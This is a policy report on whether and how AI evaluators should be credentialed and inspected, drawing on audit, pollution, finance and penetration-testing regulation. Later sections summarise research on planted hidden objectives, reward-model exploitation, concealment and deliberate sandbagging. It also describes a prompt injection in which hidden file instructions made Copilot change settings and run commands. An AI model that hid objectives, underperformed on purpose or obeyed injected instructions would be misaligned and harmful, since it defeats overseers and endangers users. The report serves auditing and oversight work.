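Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. A firm must register with the board before it may audit a company whose shares trade publicly in the United States. The board also sets auditing standards, investigates firms and fines them. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. States licensed individual accountants before the scandals, including many at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and still do.

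Inspectors review some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, without repeating any of them in full. They read the working papers and question the staff to decide whether the firm had enough evidence for each opinion. The board publishes the failures it finds in particular audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for a year, then publishes only those the firm hasn't dealt with.

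Many weak firms left the market instead of facing inspection. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 public clients stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 law. Compared with the firms that stayed, they had more often avoided their profession's peer reviews or broken the board's rules, and had done worse in reviews and inspections. Their clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improve audit quality by giving poor auditors a reason to leave.

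The link to inspection is uncertain because the same law changed many other things about auditing. A firm that avoids peer review may also do good audits but handle paperwork badly. The extra warnings are better evidence, although a new auditor may be more cautious because it doesn't know the client yet.

If the conclusion is right, it matters for AI evaluation because firms that expected to do badly under inspection withdrew without anyone having to devise an entrance test. But a competent firm with only two public clients might also have left, since preparing for inspection costs almost as much for two clients as for twenty. An AI regulator that copied the American system would need to keep the paperwork light enough for an organisation with a couple of dozen staff.

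Investors appear to have trusted company accounts more once inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under oversight at different times, depending on when their financial year ended and when their auditor was inspected. Once a company came under oversight, its share price reacted more strongly to news about earnings, and trading in its shares rose more when it filed its annual report. These results measure investors' trust, which could have increased without the accounts getting any better.

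Investors also seem to use inspection reports to judge auditors. A public company that sells new shares usually has to price them a little below the market price. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found bigger discounts at companies whose auditor was a smaller firm that had done badly in an inspection. The link was stronger at companies followed by few analysts, where investors had less information from other sources. Weak companies may choose weak auditors, which would explain part of the gap. Still, if a poor auditor makes it more expensive to raise money, even a client that wants an easy audit has a reason to avoid one. Insurers and investors could put the same pressure on AI developers, but only if someone published inspections of the developers' evaluators.

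It is hard to tell from inspection results whether audits keep getting better. The 2026 reports on the six largest firms showed improvement (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). The firms may be doing better audits, or they may have learned what inspectors look for. Comparisons with later years will be harder still because the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to revamp the inspections, Cohn reported in June. The board has also eased its new standard for firms' quality control, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

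### Gujarat's factory auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat certified its pollution auditors long before anyone checked their work. Auditors spent about a day at each factory in each of three seasons and sent a report to the state's pollution board. An auditor caught cheating could lose its certificate, and the board could void that auditor's reports on other factories. But officials thought the reports so unreliable that they barely reviewed them.

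Duflo and colleagues checked how unreliable the auditors' reports were by having engineering colleges measure the same pollution again. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

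Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who only wanted to hide pollution would have had no reason to overstate it, so many auditors probably wrote down a safe number without measuring anything. The low price of audits is further evidence of this. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000.

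The researchers tested a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and checked their work with repeat measurements. It set the fee at 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and make a small profit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same, but auditors who invented numbers could now expect to earn less.

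When audit firms worked in both systems, their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be passes at factories in the new system. But false passes continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles were just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

Two comparisons suggest that checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy each helped, though neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling as factories cleaned up, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at other factories. Near the end of the study, the researchers made repeat visits to factories in the old system, where auditors had not expected them. Auditors whose clients had just been visited began to report more accurately.

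Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform also depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win business despite the checks. Without checks, auditors could take the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. The proposed clearinghouse that would assign AI auditors to developers has this second problem unless somebody also re-examines a share of the audits.

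### What happened to the pollution

Factories in the new system cut their emissions by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the cut came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

This is because the owner of a moderately dirty factory had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

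An honest AI evaluation would also be ineffective if nobody acted on it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, which would give a developer a strong reason to fix faults before an assessor reported them. In California, the auditor gives its report to the auditee, and no one has to publish it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought a benefit of $7,300. The pollution board formally approved it in 2012 and put it in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits which factory.

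India's national rules of 2025 combine this with a stronger credential. An environmental auditor must first obtain a certificate and then register, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. According to SCC Online, experienced people can qualify on their record, newcomers must pass a national examination, and registration lasts five years. Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that auditors are assigned work at random. If auditors become more honest under these rules, it will be hard to attribute the improvement to the examination, because honesty improved greatly in Gujarat among auditors who were already certified.

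### Training and paymasters in supply chains

Skill mattered more visibly among the auditors international brands rely on to inspect their suppliers' factories. These auditors check whether a factory follows a code of conduct on matters such as working hours, wages and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Less experienced or less trained teams reported fewer violations. So did all-male teams, teams that had been to the factory before, and teams paid by the supplier instead of the buyer.

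In an earlier version, *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short and colleagues concluded that experienced, highly trained auditors were the strictest. Nobody repeated the audits to see which violations were real, so we can't tell whether the strictest auditors were also the most accurate. The teams were also not assigned at random. A buyer that distrusted a factory might itself pay for the audit and ask for the best team, and that factory would probably have more violations for any team to find.

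The result still offers some support for a credential based on training, since it suggests that some auditors miss things others would catch. It also shows that training has limits, because a well-trained team may report less when the supplier pays.

The finding about return visits is hard to apply to AI evaluation. Auditors might go easy on people they have come to know, which is a reason to send a new team each time. But METR's researchers learn a great deal about a developer's systems by working inside the company, and a new team would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. For the most demanding AI evaluations, a compulsory change of evaluators every two or three years might be a reasonable compromise, if there were enough evaluators to allow it.

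### Advisers who carry a record

A regulator can also publish what it knows about each practitioner and let customers decide. American brokers, who sell investments and advise people on them, register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body the industry funds to police itself. FINRA's free website, BrokerCheck, lists each broker's customer disputes and disciplinary history. California's register of AI auditors is required to show far less, because the state does not have to publish reports of misconduct.

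Misconduct is common enough for such a record to be useful. Egan, Matvos and Seru (*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, 2019) found that 7 per cent of American advisers had a misconduct record, and more than 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. In a 2016 draft, they calculated that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so a customer who avoided them would be considerably safer.

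About half of financial advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who do find another job in financial services within a year. This means that about 720 of every 1,000 advisers who commit misconduct either keep their jobs or are rehired in the industry within a year. Egan and colleagues found that the firms that hire them tend to pay less and to have more misconduct already.

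Customers react less to advisers' misconduct. Misconduct is concentrated at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with many elderly people, high incomes and low levels of education. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms specialise in customers who don't check records, while others attract careful customers by keeping a clean record. Many ordinary investors don't know that the records exist, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

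A bank that buys AI audits could read an auditor's public record as easily as a careful investor can, but a developer looking for a lenient auditor might choose one because its record is bad.

Advisers can also move to a less demanding regulator. The states, not FINRA, oversee people who sell insurance, although many insurance products are similar to those that brokers sell. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) found that just over a third of advisers who left the brokerage industry stayed under at least one other financial regulator. Advisers were more likely to make such a move after serious misconduct, and those with a bad history disproportionately ended up in insurance. These movers were also more likely to commit misconduct again. State politicians may be reluctant to intervene, since more than one in ten of the legislators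 who oversee insurance have sold it themselves, according to the paper.

Stricter rules can speed up this movement. FINRA proposed measures in 2018 and 2019 to push high-risk brokers out, and thousands left. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that most of them had stayed in financial services, with 98 per cent now holding a state registration to sell insurance. Brokers with past misconduct continued to have a higher rate of misconduct in insurance.

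AI auditors will have similar choices. If California removed an auditor from its list, the auditor could no longer sell covered audits there, but it could still test models' capabilities, which probably falls outside the law. It could also look for clients in Illinois, which keeps no list of auditors. States could limit this by sharing their records and asking applicants whether another state has removed them.

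### Singapore's licence for penetration testers

Penetration testers do work that overlaps with AI evaluation. They break into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Singapore has required a licence to sell this service since April 2022, and the same scheme covers companies that monitor clients' systems for attacks. A licence initially cost 500 Singapore dollars for an individual and 1,000 for a business, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022).

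The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) explains that one aim of licensing was to reduce the gap between what providers and their customers know. The current conditions, which appear in the agency's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026), deal mostly with honesty and discretion. A licence-holder must use due care and skill, avoid conflicts of interest, make no false claims and use a client's information only for the job.

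The key staff under these rules are directors, partners and managers. A firm must tell the agency within 30 days if it appoints a new one, or if one goes bankrupt or has a conviction for fraud or dishonesty. The conditions don't require testers to pass an examination. Although Singapore calls this a licence, it is closer to mandatory registration with rules of conduct.

From the end of 2026, licence-holders must also be certified under either the third tier of the Cyber Trust mark or ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard. Both concern how well a firm protects its own systems. This is a sensible requirement for firms that will hold lists of their clients' weaknesses, and AI evaluators who handle unreleased models should probably meet a similar standard. But a firm with excellent security could still miss an obvious weakness in a client's network.

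Small firms and individuals told the agency that certification would be a burden and proposed submitting other evidence instead. The agency promised to study the idea but kept the requirement. It also refused to accept SOC 2 Type II reports, which American technology companies commonly use as evidence of sound security, because the audits behind them vary in scope and rigour. A regulator of AI evaluators would face the same choice between accepting uneven evidence and requiring a certificate that a one-person firm may struggle to get.

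The agency's closing note gives no figures on whether testers have found more weaknesses since 2022, what they charge or how many have left the market. Seventeen organisations and individuals answered the consultation, and they generally supported higher standards, but several were large companies that could easily afford to meet them. Singapore's scheme is therefore a useful model for drafting a light licence, but it does not yet provide evidence that such a licence works.

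### Skill, incentives and the cost of inspecting

Even without inspection, a register lets a regulator know whom to contact, ban people, and add requirements later, as Singapore has done. But removal depends on somebody discovering bad work. Gujarat's certified auditors could be removed too, and false passes were still common.

How much inspection would help depends on whether auditors lack the skill to find faults or the incentive to report them.

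| Occupation | Does anyone examine the work afterwards? | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Company auditors | Yes, a sample | Unclear, as a poor audit can come from ignorance or from cutting corners |
| Factory auditors, Gujarat's old system | Hardly | Incentive |
| Supply-chain auditors | Not in the study | Both |
| Financial advisers | Mostly after a complaint | Incentive |
| Penetration testers, Singapore | Not under the licence conditions | Unknown |

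AI evaluators probably vary as much as these occupations do. A hiring-bias auditor who picks the rows of data that make a client look good has an incentive problem, and an inspector could catch it. Testing for dangerous capabilities is hard even for people with no reason to please the developer. An inspector can improve that work only by knowing something the evaluator doesn't, and very few people know more than the best evaluators.

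Inspectors of AI evaluations would have an advantage over Gujarat's pollution inspectors, because smoke disperses but a test of a model leaves a record of every prompt, answer and score. An inspector could read a sample months later and see whether the evaluator had checked for cheating or had drawn a conclusion from only three attempts. California already requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, so the files would exist if the state decided to inspect them. Inspection could be harder where developers don't let auditors keep copies.

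Suppose, for illustration, that 100 registered auditors each complete five audits a year, and that an inspector needs four weeks to review one audit. Inspecting one audit in five would require about nine full-time inspectors and give each auditor a 67 per cent chance of at least one inspection a year (1 − 0.8⁵). Inspecting one in twenty would require only two or three inspectors, but the chance would fall to 23 per cent. Nine inspectors would be a big loss to such a small field if they would otherwise be doing evaluations, but many of those inspecting compliance audits could be lawyers or accountants with some technical training.

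### The firm or the person?

In American company auditing, a state licence covers an individual's knowledge, while registration and inspection cover the firm. The firm decides how much time an audit gets, who works on it and whether anyone dares to upset the client, and an exam for individuals cannot test these things. Misconduct among financial advisers is much more common at some firms than at others, which also suggests that the employer matters. AI evaluation has a further reason to start with firms, because the skills are spread across a team.

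But firms can dissolve, and their staff can move. If a regulator removed a careless firm and kept no record of who worked there, those people could all join another registered firm the following week or start a new one. Training and experience also belong to people, so a client would need to know who was on a team to judge whether it was any good. Since 2017, American audit firms have had to disclose who led each public company's audit, which lets investors follow that partner from one client to the next.

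AI regulators could do something similar without testing individual evaluators. They could register and inspect firms, and require each report to name the people responsible for it. Illinois law will require reports to include those names and California law will require a register, but neither law provides for routine inspections.

A personal record could also do harm. An evaluator who takes on the most difficult tests is more likely to miss something than one who checks paperwork. In a field of a few hundred people, one published failure could end a career, so good evaluators might avoid the difficult tests, where they are most useful. The oversight board judges whether an auditor gathered enough evidence, not whether the company later collapsed. If inspectors of AI evaluators did the same, an evaluator who worked carefully but missed a fault would keep a clean record.

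## Can an examination show who evaluates AI systems well?

An examination can show that an AI evaluator knows the law, the relevant standards and the most common mistakes. It is much harder to test whether someone can find a hidden fault, and none of the main certificates for AI auditors seems to do so. Researchers have tested this by planting a fault in a model and asking teams to find it, but they did so to study auditing methods rather than to certify anyone.

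### The certificates on sale

ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit, or AAIA. Candidates have two and a half hours to answer 90 multiple-choice questions and need 450 points to pass, on a scale from 200 to 800. The exam costs $459 for members and $599 for everyone else. Applying for the certificate after passing costs another $50.

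Applicants must already have an audit or accountancy qualification. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists 16 accepted qualifications, including those of American certified public accountants and Nigeria's national accountants. An accountant who advises on IT could therefore apply without ever having trained a model, while a METR researcher with a doctorate in machine learning could not apply without one of these qualifications.

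ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists the exam as 46 per cent AI operations, 33 per cent governance and risk, and 21 per cent auditing tools and techniques. Techniques for testing AI are one of seven topics under operations. Most of the tasks on the syllabus concern a company's policies, programmes and controls, such as how it manages changes to its AI systems. Candidates may not bring notes or a calculator or open another program, so they cannot test a model or analyse a table of results.

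IEEE, the engineers' association, certifies people in AI ethics through its CertifAIEd programme. Applicants need a year's experience of using AI at work, and must take a course and pass an exam. Certification with the self-study course costs $1,198 for members and $1,448 for others.

People who want to assess other companies' products must take a further practical course, which costs $1,995. IEEE's *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?* describes a mock assessment in which participants use supplied information to describe a system and the people it affects. They then run a workshop on the values at stake and choose which criteria and evidence apply. This is the programme's most practical training, but it deals with documents and discussions rather than a model's behaviour. Graduates can pay $999 a year to mark products as assessed under the scheme. IEEE calls such an assessment "a basic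 review" that does not meet its requirements for certifying a product.

ForHumanity (2025), a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, lets anyone enter the field by completing free training and passing an exam. Its auditors mark a system compliant or non-compliant on each criterion, according to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023). ForHumanity teaches the criteria one by one, mostly in recorded lectures, and offers separate courses on laws such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's hiring law. Yes-or-no criteria make an exam easy to mark. They work well for checking whether a company has put someone in charge of a risk, but less well for judging how close a model is to helping an amateur make a pathogen.

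Several training companies certify auditors of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. CertiProf's *ISO/IEC 42001* advertises a $200 certificate for internal auditors, with a one-week course and a single attempt at the exam. Lead auditors, who run whole audits, usually have to meet more requirements. PECB, a Canadian certifier, requires an exam, five years' work experience and 300 hours of audit work for its full lead auditor title, but those hours don't show whether the person audited well.

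| Certificate | Who may apply? | How do candidates qualify? | What keeps it valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA AAIA | People with a listed audit or accountancy qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions | Ten hours of AI training a year |
| IEEE CertifAIEd Professional | People with a year's experience of using AI at work | A course and an exam | Renewal after three years |
| IEEE Lead Assessor | CertifAIEd Professionals and earlier assessors | A mock assessment | A yearly licence to use the logo |
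| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Anyone | Courses and exams on audit criteria | Continuing education |
| PECB ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | People with five years' work experience | An exam and 300 hours of audit work | Renewal after three years |

Buyers have little help comparing these certificates. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to establish, and that no issuer had accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body. ISACA's candidate guide lists four of its older certificates, but not the AAIA, as accredited in America under the international standard for certifying people. Accreditation would show that an issuer runs its exams properly, but buyers would still need evidence that people who pass find more faults than people who don't. None of the issuers offers such evidence in describing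 its certificate.

### What evaluators need to know

A study by the British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, concluded that every AI auditor should understand AI's risks and how to reduce them, the relevant law and ethics, and the sector that uses the system. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. People who audit a company's governance rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

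The certificates cover this list unevenly. The AAIA is strongest on risk and governance, ForHumanity's courses on the law, and IEEE's on a system's effects on people. None of them would teach an auditor much about how a hospital or a bank works. The largest gap is in technical assessment. The courses could teach someone a good part of a governance auditor's job, but not how to bypass a model's safeguards. The UK government also found that assurance firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

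Experts agree more about which subjects an auditor should know than about how much of each is needed. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, a command of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should certify them. The researchers recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. This would be fairer than one exam for everyone, but some tracks would have very few candidates.

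### Questions that go out of date

The current AAIA syllabus dates from June 2025, but knowledge of what AI models can do can go out of date within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

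The methods an exam covers go out of date, as facts do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. An older exam might have given full marks to a candidate who proposed running the test and recording what the model did. A good answer now would also explain how to check whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

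Examiners cannot easily keep up with changes in AI. ISACA tries out new questions on candidates before scoring them, which is fair but takes time. Certificate holders stay certified for years without retaking the exam. They renew every three years through continuing education, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations. ISACA requires at least ten hours of AI training a year, according to its *How to get AAIA certified*, which is little for a field that changes so fast.

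An exam could concentrate on knowledge that lasts, such as how to draw a sample, when to distrust a score and what counts as a conflict of interest, but it would then show less about whether someone can test the latest model. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), describes the same trade-off in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates generally go out of date sooner.

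### The software engineering examination

Americans have already tried licensing a young and fast-changing computing occupation, software engineering. Texas began in 1998. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the exams that states use to license engineers, introduced one for software engineering. In 2018, after giving the exam five times to a total of 81 candidates, it announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last.

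The country had more than a million software developers, but few had any reason to take the exam. Most states let engineers work on their employer's own products without a licence, and employers rarely asked for one. IEEE's computer society supported the exam, but the Association for Computing Machinery, another large professional body, had opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought software engineering was too immature for a licence to assure anyone that a program was safe.

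The exam failed, but 81 candidates are too few to show whether it measured skill well. With about 16 candidates at a sitting, examiners also can't easily tell whether a low pass rate means the exam was hard or the group was weak. A general exam for AI auditors could avoid this problem, since the British government estimates that AI assurance employs 12,500 people in the UK alone. But an exam in testing models' knowledge of pathogens might attract ten candidates a year. Even if a law forced specialists to take it, there would be too few for examiners to set the pass mark reliably.

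### How many of those who pass are competent?

Even a fairly accurate exam can certify mostly the wrong people if few of the candidates are competent. Suppose 100 people apply and 20 are competent. If the exam passes 90 per cent of the competent candidates and 30 per cent of the rest, 18 competent people and 24 others pass. The share of competent evaluators rises from 20 per cent of applicants to 43 per cent of certificate holders, but a client who picked a certificate holder at random would still probably get an incompetent one.

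If only 43 per cent of certified evaluators in the earlier market example were competent, clients would pay about $93,000 for a certified evaluator. Competent evaluators need $130,000, so they would leave the market.

Of the 58 people who fail this exam, only two are competent, so the exam would be more useful for warning clients about someone who failed than for recommending someone who passed. But issuers publish the names of certificate holders, not of those who failed.

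Requiring candidates to pass a second exam would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. About 16 competent candidates and seven others would pass both, so 69 per cent of certificate holders would be competent. But 19 per cent of the competent candidates, about four of the original 20, would fail at least one exam. Independence is also hard to achieve. Two multiple-choice papers on the same syllabus would mostly pass the same people, including those who are simply good at multiple-choice papers.

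It would be better to improve the first exam. If it passed only 10 per cent of incompetent candidates, 69 per cent of certificate holders would again be competent, and only two competent people would fail. Attracting better candidates would also help. If half the applicants were competent, 75 per cent of those who passed the original exam would be competent. An entry requirement could produce such a pool of applicants if it selected for the right skill, but an accountancy qualification probably does not select for skill at testing dangerous capabilities.

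Retakes can undo most of the benefit, as they did in the market example. If candidates who are not competent have a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, 76 per cent of them will pass within the four attempts that ISACA allows in 12 months. Nearly all the competent candidates will pass too, so only 25 per cent of certificate holders will be competent, slightly more than the 20 per cent among applicants. This is a pessimistic case, because some people will learn what they lacked between attempts, and the fee will deter others from retaking the examination.

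### When experts disagree about the answer

Examiners need to know the right answers, but experts often disagree in the hardest parts of AI evaluation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge research ideas, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled the better one. It estimated that humans would match the labels 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best AI model matched them 60 per cent of the time.

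Choosing between research proposals differs from evaluating a model, but an evaluator with a week and a limited budget must make similar choices about which tests are worth running. Suppose an exam on this skill had ten pairs of proposals and a pass mark of eight. A candidate who matched the experts 77 per cent of the time would have only a 59 per cent chance of passing, compared with about 5 per cent for one who guessed.

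A longer exam would reduce the role of luck. With 92 pairs and a pass mark of 60, almost everyone who matched the experts 77 per cent of the time would pass and almost every guesser would fail. But the examiner would need new pairs for each sitting and experts to label them, in a field already short of experts. The labels are also opinions, so a candidate who noticed something the experts had missed would lose marks for it. Such an exam could screen out people with poor judgement but not reliably identify the best evaluators.

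### Planting a fault

A proficiency test avoids disputes about the right answer by using items whose true condition the examiner already knows. American medical laboratories take these tests. For many kinds of analysis, an outside programme sends each laboratory five samples three times a year, and the laboratory usually has to get at least four right.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did something similar with an AI model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers train chatbots partly by having another AI system, called a reward model, score their answers. The researchers trained a chatbot to seek high scores by exploiting the reward model's biases, whether or not the user benefited. They first gave it made-up documents describing 52 biases, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases, and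 it exploited the rest too. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

Four teams that did not know the model's objective had three days to find it. The three that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The result therefore reflects access as much as skill. If an examiner gave every candidate full access, a pass might be a poor guide to how the same team would do for a client that allowed much less.

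Later work has made this kind of test more practical. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users too readily or opposing AI regulation. An examiner with a collection like this could give each team several models, so one lucky guess would matter less. But candidates could practise on any public model, so the examiner would also need to make new ones and keep them secret.

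A good proficiency test must include models with no planted fault, or a team could pass by reporting a problem every time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, included such models. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The other team could not reliably tell which ones did. A team that guessed would have classified at least four of the five correctly 19 per cent of the time, so a real exam would need more models.

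That study also shows how hard it would be to choose a pass mark. If a licence had required evaluators to detect this kind of underperformance, it might have excluded some of the most capable people in the field. If the pass mark were low enough for them to qualify, the public might think that licensed evaluators could detect underperformance that they often miss.

A team that passed a proficiency test would have shown that it could find certain kinds of planted faults, with a certain level of access, in a few days. This is better evidence of skill than 90 multiple-choice answers. But accidental faults may look quite different from planted ones, and the most worrying faults may be of a kind that no examiner has thought of. The result would also apply to the team as a whole, not to any one member.

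A pass also wouldn't show how hard the team works when it isn't taking a test. An examiner could find out if a developer agreed to pose as a client and commission an evaluation of a faulty model, without the team knowing it was a test. This would check evaluators' ordinary work, as repeat measurements did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, and it would test honesty as well as skill.

### Can an exam make evaluators more honest?

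Exams affect what candidates study, and there is some evidence that this changes how they later behave. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, studied a qualifying exam for American investment advisers. In 2010 the examiners shifted part of the exam from rules and ethics to technical material. The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam.

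Advisers who passed the exam version with more on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers that had scandals. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the exam influenced what advisers considered acceptable, as well as teaching them particular rules. Advisers were not assigned to a version at random, so those who qualified earlier may have differed in other ways. Comparing colleagues in the same office makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole gap.

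In the AAIA exam, ethics shares one of 17 topics with regulations, standards and leading practices. Giving it more space might help in work such as bias auditing, where it is easy to flatter a client. Ethics questions would also date more slowly than questions about benchmarks. But an exam would be a weak substitute for better incentives. Gujarat's reforms cut false passes by 80 per cent, while misconduct among the advisers was a quarter lower.

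### When AI agents do the testing

AI agents can now write tests, run them, mark the answers and draft the report. ISACA's syllabus already includes using AI to plan, carry out and report on audits. If agents do most of the work, a personal certificate covers only their supervisor, but the quality of the evaluation depends heavily on the uncertified agents.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the model with a hidden objective that the four human teams had investigated. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The agents used models from mid-2025, and current models are far more capable.

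An evaluator's abilities can change suddenly when a new model replaces the one behind their AI agents, but their certificate stays the same. It would make more sense to test people together with the agents they use, and to repeat the test after a major change. The agents' part would be quick to repeat. An examiner could run an agent on dozens of deliberately altered models in a day and measure how often it succeeds, whereas a human team might take three days to examine one.

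The supervisor would still need to know how to check the agents' work. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tests and marks 20 of the answers wrongly. A supervisor who rereads 20 answers at random has about a one in three chance of seeing any of the mistakes. The supervisor would have to reread about 140 for a 95 per cent chance. An exam could easily cover this, and the AAIA already includes sampling.

A certificate would help less with conflicts of interest. An evaluator might use a developer's own model to test that developer's next one, and the two could share blind spots. Testing the evaluator would reveal this only if the planted faults happened to fall in those blind spots. Requiring every report to name the models used in the testing would be a simpler safeguard.

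People may also need to keep deciding what to test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the comparison of safety proposals with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it, although such models do very well on tasks with clear answers. A certificate for people who supervise AI agents should therefore cover judgement about which tests are worth running, which is also one of the hardest skills to examine.

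## Would compulsory credentials shut out independent researchers?

California's register probably won't affect most independent researchers, because it covers people who check a company's legal compliance for a client. A more broadly worded law could require a credential from professors, journalists and volunteers who test AI systems on their own initiative. In the United States, such a law would likely be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. But a credential can help independent researchers if it entitles them to access that companies would otherwise deny them.

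### What outsiders have found

Three cases from 2025 show what a ban on testing without a credential could cost.

Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested AI models that can summarise case notes for social workers. Rickman copied the care records of 617 older people in London, changed the person's sex in each copy, and had the models summarise both versions. The summaries from Google's Gemma tended to describe men's health problems more directly and play down women's needs, while those from Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council that relied on Gemma's summaries might have given women less care than men with identical needs.

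In April the Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of which had engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were underage. Meta called the tests contrived but restricted what minors' accounts could do. According to the newspaper, some Meta staff had already raised concerns internally.

In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published flaws in AI coding tools almost every day. One was in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. An attacker could hide instructions in a project's files to make Copilot change its own settings and then run commands on the programmer's computer without asking permission. Microsoft released a fix the same month.

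All these products were already in use, so anyone who had tested them beforehand had missed the fault, kept quiet about it or failed to get it fixed. The outsiders did not need the developer's consent to start, and no client could stop them from publishing. Three successes don't show that outsiders are better testers than paid evaluators, especially as nobody counts the outsiders' false alarms.

### Three people and one definition

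Whether a compulsory credential would apply to independent researchers depends on how the law defines the work. The definition might cover a professor who sends thousands of invented CVs to a hiring tool and publishes the difference in scores between men and women, a volunteer who finds a way round a chatbot's filters and tells the company, or a consultant hired by a developer to confirm that the developer is following its published safety framework, as state law requires.

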